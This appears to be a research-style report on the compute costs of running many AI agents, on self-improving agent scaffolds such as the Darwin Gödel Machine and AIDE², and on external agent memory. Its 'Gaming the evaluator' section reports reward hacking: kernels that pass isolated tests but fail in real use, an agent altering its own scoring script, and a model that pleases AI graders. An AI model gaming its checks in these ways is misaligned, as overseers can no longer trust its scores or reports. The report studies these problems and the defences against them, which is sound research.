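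K2.5 has 32 billion active weights and needs about two operations per weight, or 64 billion operations, for each token. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the same rule, which leaves out the extra work of attending to a long text. A B200 can in theory perform 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, enough for 140,000 tokens. In the test it processed 3,879 tokens a second, under 3 per cent of that peak. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so only a ninth of the total, or 431 tokens a second per chip, was new text.

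| Hardware | Agents at once | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H200s | 64 | 90 million |
| One server with 8 B200s | 128 | 300 million |
| 1,000 H200s | 8,000 | 11 billion |
| 1,000 B200s | 16,000 | 37 billion |

On the B200s each agent writes about 2.3 million tokens a day. Based on SemiAnalysis' estimate of what the chips cost to own and run, each million tokens read or written costs $0.14. At that rate, one of AISI's 50-million-token attempts would cost about $7.

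A server may be able to run more or fewer real agents than the benchmark suggests. Agents often work with 100,000 tokens of text or more, which takes up memory and slows each step, so fewer fit on a server. But they also process the same text repeatedly, so the server can store the results and reuse them. The chips can also serve other agents while one waits for its tests to finish.

The chips' low use comes from waiting for weights to arrive from memory. To write one token, the chips must fetch every active weight, about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. This takes four B200s half a millisecond, during which they could perform nearly 300 times as many operations as one token requires. Serving many agents together lets them share the fetched weights, but in a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens need different experts. If 64 agents each use 8 of K2.5's 384 experts, chosen at random, together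 they need about three-quarters of the experts at every layer.

Large installations get round this by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each expert serves more agents at once. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB200 rack, which closely links 72 chips, handled 2.4 times as many tokens per chip as ordinary B200 servers at a typical speed per user, though the advantage vanished when users wanted their text much faster. According to SemiAnalysis, the rack does better at typical speeds because the chips must exchange data at every expert layer, and ordinary links between servers are too slow to do this well.

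Older chips can also generate tokens at a high rate in a large, carefully engineered service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in 2025 for models with 37 billion active weights. The models generated 168 billion tokens in one day. DeepSeek calculated a daily cost of $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 1,800 H800 chips. That is 93 billion tokens a day per 1,000 chips, two and a half times the figure for the newer B200s in the table, partly because more than half the input had already been processed and stored.

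Bigger models reduce all these numbers. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, reports that K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes and uses 104 billion weights per token. The model doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s, and each token needs more than three times as much arithmetic as with K2.5.

### Writing a token compared with training on one

Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight. Training on a token takes those two plus about four more, which are used to work backwards through the network and find how each weight should change. Generating three tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as training on one.

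Measured in chip time, the comparison reverses, and writing a token takes more than training on one. During training the chips process whole documents at once, so each fetch of the weights from memory serves far more tokens. If a B200 trains at 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, it would train K2.5 on about 4,100 tokens a second. In SemiAnalysis' test it wrote 431 a second while also reading the prompts. On these numbers, writing one token takes as much chip time as training on nearly ten. With DeepSeek's more efficient service and the same assumption about training, writing one token takes as much as training on about one and a half.

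Counting operations alone therefore underestimates the resources needed to run a population of agents. It also underestimates the resources needed for RL, because a model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them.

### More tokens from the same chips

The holder of a model can start reducing this inefficiency immediately through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts K2.5's memory from 2,000 gigabytes to 500, and Moonshot originally released the model in a 4-bit format, INT4. That format suits older chips, which unpack the weights and calculate at higher precision. The B200 can calculate directly in another 4-bit format, NVFP4. In SemiAnalysis' tests, switching from INT4 to NVFP4 on the same chips cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7.

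That conversion required no permission and no training cluster. The hosting company Baseten describes expanding the released weights to 16 bits and recompressing them into NVFP4, using its own sample of typical requests to preserve quality. It also added speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model then needs fewer passes to produce text of the same quality. Tech Edition (2025) reports Nvidia's claim that this tripled the throughput of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

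Other savings come from better kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, and from compressing the stored text. AI agents can write kernels and test them reliably by checking that each new kernel gives the same numbers as the old one and timing whether it is faster. If a team of agents made its own model run three times as fast, the same hardware could run three times as many agents to look for the next saving, and this loop could continue without retraining the model.

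Two things limit the loop. First, the B200 in SemiAnalysis' test was already running at nearly 3 per cent of its theoretical maximum, so without reducing the arithmetic per token, no kernel could speed it up more than about 36 times, and memory limits would stop the gains well before that. Second, the savings multiply the number of agents, but adding agents improves performance only slowly. If success grows with the logarithm of tokens, as in AISI's hacking tests, tripling the tokens adds only about one and a half times as many points as doubling them.

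### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest publicly described inference run took place in September 2026 and addressed the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asked whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing around 130 billion tokens and sending each other 2.7 million messages.

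OpenAI gave the agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also set them easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and had its Codex tool gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 more hours turning it into a form that Lean could check.

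The effort combined almost everything that makes inference compute useful: long runs, many different approaches in parallel, a partial result to build on, and a verifier that doesn't accept wrong proofs. People still chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided when to share ideas.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. The hardware alone could cost much less. Each agent wrote an average of about 41 tokens a second. By SemiAnalysis' measurements, about 1,250 B200s could run 10,000 copies of K2.5 at that speed, and using them for 88 hours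 would cost about $215,000. Longer texts would raise that cost, as would a larger model, and OpenAI's may well be larger than K2.5.

K2.5 would almost certainly not have found the proof, though. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it started the effort because that model had done so well on its benchmarks. The model was also still in training during the run, and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version when one became available. OpenAI hasn't said how far the agents would have got with the version they started with.

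Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports a dispute over credit. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, a little of what looks like the product of 88 hours of computing was already in the weights.

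The Euler result is more relevant to anyone with modest hardware. It used a hundred agents, and one server with eight B200s can run 128 on a model the size of K2.5. If OpenAI's model is no bigger than K2.5, someone who stole it could have run as many agents on one such server.

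## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A better scaffold can both raise a fixed model's score and cut its running costs. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules and goals the player must discover by trying moves. According to Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 per cent in an adapted one. ARC Prize recorded the perfect score in November 2026.

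Both runs used the same weights but different setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups more fully for an earlier version of the model. The adapted setup raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. At low reasoning effort, it raised the score from 17.5 to 98 per cent.

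OpenAI had found the cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features, so the standard scaffold's poor fit probably explains much of the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone running a model from its weights can make the same fix, because they can store all of its reasoning, including the parts that OpenAI hides from customers.

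The setup can even change which model ranks first. Paktechstan reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, with 81.2 per cent. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, behind GPT-6.2, and its figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match those models' adapted runs.

People found those two settings by studying the model's games. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write and execute code, and the model built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the board. An agent that can write such programs can also edit the program that runs it.

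### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit it as it would any other program. The agent reads the scaffold and the logs of its failures, then writes a change. A test program runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and later rounds build on the versions that score well.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about an AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead. It started with a deliberately simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. On the main test, the same frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both solved the problems and wrote the changes to the scaffold.

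The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each of 80 rounds it picks one to modify, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants, though any version can be picked. That version examines its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new version first attempts 10 tasks as a check that it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt another 140.

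The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves a tool that edits single passages instead of whole files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose among them. The final SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but scored below the best proprietary ones. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

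The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad rewrite made the next improvement harder, and the system did worse.

They also tried having the original agent do every rewrite, however good its descendants became, and progress soon faded. This is some evidence that improvements compound, since the improved agents seem to have been better at making further ones. But the original agent could change a line of code only by replacing the whole file, so a better editing tool would have helped with later rewrites as well as the test problems. An agent that starts with good tools has less to gain this way.

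### Changing the improver as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the machine's successors changed this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, so it can keep building on a version that performs poorly itself but has strong descendants. Hyperagents can rewrite the routine that proposes its rewrites. Meta-Harness, a related system, searches over entire scaffolds, but the search program is separate from the scaffolds it edits.

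Many such systems use coding scores to guide the search, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at redesigning agents. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI wanted to improve an agent's ability to do AI research, so they built AIDE², which measures research performance directly.

### The two loops of AIDE²

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a score to improve. It edits the program, runs it, checks the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on tokens and on running its code. Then it submits one version. Each task involves training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style optimisation problems, or improving the scaffolds of other agents.

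Each task has a public score, which the agent sees while it works, and a hidden score on data that it never sees. An agent's grade is the average of its hidden scores:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here T is the number of tasks, and r₁ is the hidden score of the version submitted for the first task. Each agent attempts every task several times, and the system averages the results.

The outer loop applies the same procedure to the research agent. The agent's code is the program to edit, and g is the score to improve. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, it becomes the next version to be rewritten. All the agents have the same budget for each task, so they cannot raise their grades just by using more resources.

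Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes in the outer loop, while the agents under test in the inner loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker and cheaper model. Grading a candidate costs far more than proposing one, so it made sense to save money on the agents. At these budgets, Gemini 3 Flash also did at least as well as the more expensive models that Srikanth and colleagues tried. Someone with only one strong model could use it for both roles, or have it redesign agents that run on a small open model.

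The outer agent, AIDE-human, was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. The first inner agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an older Weco agent. Each accepted rewrite of the inner agent became the starting point for the next, but the improved agents never took over the rewriting from AIDE-human.

### Seven improvements in eight days

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, making 100 candidates including AIDE₀. Seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, each raised the best grade, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778 overall. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs yielded two and four accepted rewrites.

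AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from a single draft. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, sorts its solutions by five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and divides its attempts among them. It usually chooses a strategy with a standard formula that adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Every fifth step, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy, so it can get past a dead end without starting again.

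AIDE₈₅ also reads much less than AIDE₀, which put every earlier solution and its output into each new prompt. If each solution and its output took 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt would be 200,000 tokens long, and the agent would have read about 10 million tokens over 100 steps. With a 4,000-token summary in each prompt instead, it would read only 400,000. In the actual runs, AIDE₈₅'s prompts by the end were about 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on two sets of tasks, over 40 times shorter on a third and 7 times shorter on a fourth. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

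Many rejected rewrites were textbook ideas. The outer agent tried separate populations that exchange solutions, tournaments judged by a language model, and majority votes on what to submit. According to its own analyses, combining several model calls in this way spent money that could have paid for more search.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared four agents on tasks not used in the selection. In the table, AIDE₄₇ is the best agent from the first half of the run, and the margins are one standard error.

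| Test | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, contest performance) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, percentile) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases, per cent improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting, gain in skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

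AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE-human on the programming contests, but the difference between them on the machine-learning competitions and the research codebases is small enough to be due to chance. The weather result is striking because nothing in the selection tasks resembled it, though it is only one task. Both improved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model in all three of their runs, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found a comparable solution at most once.

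Most of the improvement came by step 47, and the last two accepted rewrites made a clear difference only on the programming contests. Some of the gain came from repairing a weak starting point. AIDE₀'s prompts sometimes grew too long for the model to read, which ended five of its runs on the research codebases early. None of the other three agents had this problem. The loop matched or beat two years of engineering on these tests, but it beat a good scaffold much less consistently than it beat AIDE₀.

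### Moving a scaffold to another model

A scaffold found with one model often helps another. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the original simple agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent. With the simple scaffold, the newer Claude had done no better than the older one, so its advantage appeared only with better tools.

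Transfer between kinds of task was less even. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. SWE-bench may have produced the more useful scaffold because its problems are harder, often requiring changes to several files, whereas Polyglot exercises mostly involve one.

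Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with three models, on a budget of $20 per run. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the improved scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 with the original. The gains on machine-learning competitions were smaller, and Fable 5 showed none beyond the margin of error. These results agree with the earlier comparisons, where strong models gained little from elaborate scaffolds, and suggest that even a strong model can perform much worse with a poor one.

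Transfer reduces the compute needed to find a better scaffold. Someone short of compute can search with a small model and then run the scaffold with a large one, although they still need to check that the gain carries over. They can also keep the scaffold when a better open model comes out. They may not need to search at all, since Zhang and colleagues published their system's code and the changes that led to its best agents.

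### Gaming the evaluator

A loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep tricks that raise the score without improving the work, a problem known as reward hacking. AIDE²'s hidden scores guard against this. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores, so a loop that relied on those scores would have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking on a kind of task the loop had never used, writing faster kernels. Each agent tried to speed up a kernel in an isolated test, and the researchers then put that kernel into the training program of a real neural network. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2 per cent faster in the isolated test but crashed, or lost more than half of its speed-up, in real use. AIDE₀ produced hacks in 55 per cent of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE-human each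 in 39 per cent, and AIDE₈₅ in 32 per cent.

The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is from 21 cases to 12, and AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE-human is only 3 cases, which could easily be due to chance. The measure also doesn't distinguish a deliberate trick from an honest optimisation that works only in the test. Still, a fall makes sense, because selection on hidden scores favours agents whose solutions work on new data. One accepted change may have contributed directly. It added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that a hidden test would score the result, along with an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise.

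AIDE₈₅ also included a patch for a bug in one task's scoring script, which made every test case fail if any one did. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also means an agent's code could affect how the system scored it, and an agent might have used the same access to cheat. The repair may have raised the score without making the agent any better at research. If so, the rise to 0.778 slightly overstates the improvement, though the outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

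More capable models may be harder to keep honest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Someone who uses such a model both to rewrite a scaffold and to judge the rewrites could see grades rise with little real progress.

Even an honest agent stops improving once a fixed test can no longer distinguish good versions from better ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from a team led by the University of Cambridge, is designed to avoid this by improving the evaluator along with the agent. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes an evaluator that stays fixed for a phase so that scores remain comparable. At the end of the phase, a new evaluator that does better on examples with trusted answers can replace it,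 and the system then discards the old scores.

In scientific writing, the resulting agents' papers were accepted 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as papers from earlier self-improving systems, but the judges were also AI agents. In grading mathematical proofs, where trusted answers provide a more reliable check, accuracy rose by 9 per cent. The method depends on trusted answers, which may be expensive to obtain for research plans or long engineering projects.

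### The ignition test

Each of the seven accepted rewrites in AIDE²'s main run built on the last, but they could not compound because AIDE-human did all the rewriting and never changed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, the ignition test, to find out whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues used AIDE₄₇ as the starting point for six new runs of 50 steps each. In three of them, AIDE₄₇ was also the outer agent, so it rewrote its own code. In the other three, AIDE-human did the rewriting. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The researchers call the result inconclusive, though they saw no sign that AIDE₄₇ was clearly worse at rewriting the code.

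The two agents may also differ in speed, which the averages don't show. The runs led by AIDE₄₇ came close to their final grade after about 20 steps, and those led by AIDE-human after about 40. Three runs on each side are too few to tell whether this difference is real. If it is, the improved agent makes progress about twice as fast, which would matter much more for compounding than the final gap of 0.002.

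Both sides also finished close to 0.778, the final grade of the main run. Perhaps Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks with any scaffold at this budget, in which case even a much better improver would have finished with about the same grade. A test with more room for improvement, or a stronger inner model, could check this.

AIDE-human produced AIDE₄₇, so comparing the two is the right way to decide which should run the outer loop. But testing whether the rewrites made the agent a better improver than AIDE₀ would also require runs led by AIDE₀. Because AIDE-human was already a strong agent, AIDE₄₇ might have improved greatly on AIDE₀ in this respect and still only matched AIDE-human.

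All of these comparisons are difficult because an agent's search takes a different course each time and the scores of its solutions also vary. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the grade as too small to mean anything. Picking the best of many noisy grades also favours lucky ones. If the random error had a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade among 100 equally good agents would be about 0.025 above their true level, which is a third of the rise in AIDE²'s main run. The outside benchmarks show that much of that rise was real, but a lucky grade can still harm the search because better agents may then score below it.

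Running each agent more times reduces the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. Cheaper models can reduce the cost. In one Red Queen experiment, Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra did part of the work alongside an OpenAI model. This cut the token cost of the search about 13-fold, and the pair performed nearly as well as the OpenAI model alone.

A decisive ignition test would still have to be very large. Suppose final grades vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one improver leads to grades 0.005 higher than the other. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level would require more than 60 runs with each improver. At 50 steps per run, that means grading over 6,000 agents, about 20 times as many as in the six runs of the ignition test. Someone who has a model could benefit without this proof, by putting the improved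 agent in charge and seeing how far it gets. But outsiders will have only weak evidence about whether the gains from such loops compound until someone runs a bigger experiment.

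## Memory kept outside the weights

Unless the scaffold saves something when an agent finishes a task, the next session starts from scratch. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) points out that coding agents reread the whole codebase every time a user opens a new session.

An external memory, which belongs to tier one, is text or code that the scaffold stores and later puts back into the model's context. Ren and colleagues describe changes of this kind as faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, which consolidate learning more slowly but more stably. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on continual learning (learning while a system is in use) now treats the problem as one of managing this text.

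The simplest memory is the complete record of earlier tasks. If the record grows too long, the model can keep short notes instead, or the scaffold can store past attempts in a database and retrieve the few that resemble the current task. A playbook is a single document of advice that a model edits after every task. A skill library holds procedures, either as written instructions or as programs. In *SKILLFLOW*, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families of similar workflows, agents start with an empty library, work through a family in order, write skills based on what happened and patch the skills that fail. A big advantage of programs over advice is that the agent can test them before saving them.

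### One cycle, step by step

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that shows how such a memory works. The agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have cryptic names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused.

1. **Write.** The agent gets absurd prices, runs more queries, and finds that the electronics table records whole cents while the other tables use dollars. After answering, it saves a note with the rule, the name of the table and the query that revealed the problem.
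2. **Retrieve.** A later question concerns cheap cameras. A small embedding model turns the question and every stored note into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold picks the closest notes and adds them to the prompt.
3. **Use.** The model divides by 100 in its first query. If it needs 3 queries instead of 12, its score on the question rises from 20 to 80 per cent.
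4. **Revise.** Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and reformats columns. The old query may now fail, or it may run and return a wrong answer. The agent has to realise that its note is out of date and replace it, or it will make the same mistake on every later question about electronics.

### How much agents learn on the job

A strong model may do well on all 40 questions without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each question. Their normalised gain is

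(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that averages 0.40 out of 1 when starting fresh and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 0.25, because its score rose by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

Across six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and a strategy game, the best result came from the simplest form of memory, which was to keep the model's full history in view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent this way, and 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. With the notepad, its scores were barely better than those of GPT-5.4 with no memory. ACE, a system that edits a playbook after each problem, gained 8.6 per cent and cost more than any other system, at about $63 for a full run. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

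In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card game, 10 or 30 times in a row without measurable improvement. They had the rulebook and a card database, Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes, and their goal was to do well in the last fifth of the games. Their scores stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert human reaches.

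The models tried too few types of deck in the practice games to learn much worth writing down. Players choose among 32 broad types, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, which added 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. So a frozen model can benefit from notes that it seems unable to write for itself, and a few good notes from a human expert would therefore be valuable to anyone running many copies of the model.

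These results support only limited conclusions, because the models in both studies are no longer the strongest. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frozen model can work out an unfamiliar game within a session if its scaffold preserves its reasoning, but those games are much simpler than Earthborne Rangers. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has agents maintain a skill library over a sequence of tasks, finds that stronger models benefit from this more reliably than weaker ones. However, *SkillLearnBench* compared four ways of learning skills automatically, with six models, and found that the learned skills fell well short of human-written ones.

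Morpheus is another benchmark on learning at work, but its published experiments, as gmagazine describes them, did not test whether a frozen frontier model can learn from its notes. Skyfall AI, a start-up that came out of stealth in July 2026, built Morpheus to simulate businesses that never reset, so an agent's decisions keep affecting what happens later. One of the company's investors called it the first real test of whether AI can reason through a living business. In the experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro only supplied demonstrations. Skyfall fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on them and then trained it further with four RL methods. All four did badly, which is evidence only about those ways of changing weights in a small model.

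### Letting an AI design the memory

People designed all the memory systems in these tests, and a design that works well for one job may work badly for another. In a kitchen, it is useful to remember where objects are, but in a puzzle it is more useful to remember strategies. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) instead had a model write a separate memory system for each job.

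The method, ALMA, represents each memory design as a Python program with two main functions. One stores potentially useful information from the record of an agent's attempt, and the other takes a new task and returns text for the prompt. GPT-5 could design the rest freely, using databases, graphs or calls to other models. In each of 11 rounds, it studied up to five earlier designs and their logs, proposed changes, wrote the code and fixed any errors. ALMA keeps every design in an archive and chooses among them much as the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses among agents.

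To score a design, ALMA gave it to an agent running on GPT-5-nano, a small model. The agent first gathered experience on one half of a set of tasks. ALMA then froze the memory and measured how often the agent succeeded on the other half. Xiong and colleagues ran this search on four text-based environments: household chores, text adventures, a puzzle game with changeable rules, and dungeon exploration. They then tested the best design for each environment on new tasks, using both GPT-5-nano and the stronger GPT-5-mini.

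| Memory design | Average success with GPT-5-nano | Average success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Most similar past attempt | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ReasoningBank (lessons from each task) | 7.5% | 40.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (one growing document) | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| G-Memory (a graph of insights and key steps) | 7.7% | 46.0% |
| ALMA | 12.3% | 53.9% |

Of the human designs, the one that shows the model its most similar past attempt did best on average. This fits the strong performance of full histories in Asawa and colleagues' tests. A summary written after one task may leave out a detail that a later task needs. ALMA's designs did even better on average, although with GPT-5-mini the Dynamic Cheatsheet beat them in the puzzle game.

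ALMA's designs helped the stronger model more. On Asawa and colleagues' measure, the gain was about 7 per cent of the room for improvement with GPT-5-nano and 22 per cent with GPT-5-mini. But changing the model mattered much more than changing the memory. GPT-5-mini with no memory succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-5-nano with the best memory.

The archive probably helped too. When Xiong and colleagues always built on the highest-scoring design in the household environment, the result with GPT-5-mini was 77.1 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the normal search. They did not let designs keep changing during deployment, because judging each candidate takes many runs and they didn't have enough computing power. The improvements could add up, but this experiment couldn't show them compounding, because GPT-5 never used the memories it designed, so a better memory did not make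 it a better designer.

### Where external memory fails

Keeping a full record of every task works only for a while. Suppose each task adds 20,000 tokens to the record. A model that can read 256,000 tokens at once runs out of room during the thirteenth task. A model with a large enough context window would read 15.6 million tokens over 40 tasks if it read the whole record once at the start of each. That would cost about $2 at the $0.14 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis' figures imply for K2.5. Ten times as many tasks would cost about a hundred times as much, because the model would read the record more often and the record would be longer. Short summaries, like those of AIDE²'s best agent, avoid this but risk losing an important detail.

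Searching a large memory introduces errors. If a task depends on five separate notes and the search finds each one 90 per cent of the time, it finds all five in only 59 per cent of attempts. Similar wording is also a poor guide to usefulness. A lesson from debugging a weather model could help an agent write a chess program, even though the two tasks share hardly any words. Adding more entries can make performance worse. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, skills and specialist agents in stages while keeping the model fixed, and agents began to fail at tasks they had previously solved. In the worst case, its measure of performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7 per cent after it added more specialist agents.

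Wrong notes are more dangerous than missing ones, especially in a shared memory. Suppose an agent blames a failed experiment on the learning rate when the cause was a data-loading bug, and records that high learning rates don't work. Other agents that read the note avoid high learning rates, so they never produce the evidence that would correct it. Some also write new notes based on it, which remain even if the original is deleted.

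An agent can limit the damage from false claims in its memory by storing each claim with its evidence and a date, and by retesting claims that many others depend on. MemProbe, a memory system built for the evaluation framework *AgentCL*, filters out unreliable experience before consolidating the rest. Filtering still requires a way to identify unreliable experience, and in research that may take another expensive experiment.

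Some skills may also be hard to put into words. In Earthborne Rangers, damage takes cards away and so shortens the time left to play. An expert takes about 0.6 points of damage per round and a random player 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, because they often rushed towards objectives without first dealing with threats. The rule "deal with threats first" is easy to write down, but applying it means judging which threats matter on a crowded table and which cards to use on them. Still, the success of the more detailed guide suggests that the first one had left out some things that can be put into words. Nobody knows how much of a researcher's judgement could be written down.

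### Remembering facts and getting better at research

In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the work on Continual Learning Bench, warns that recalling a fact does not show that a system has learned something that improves its later performance. This matters for an agent trying to improve itself, because it could remember more without performing better.

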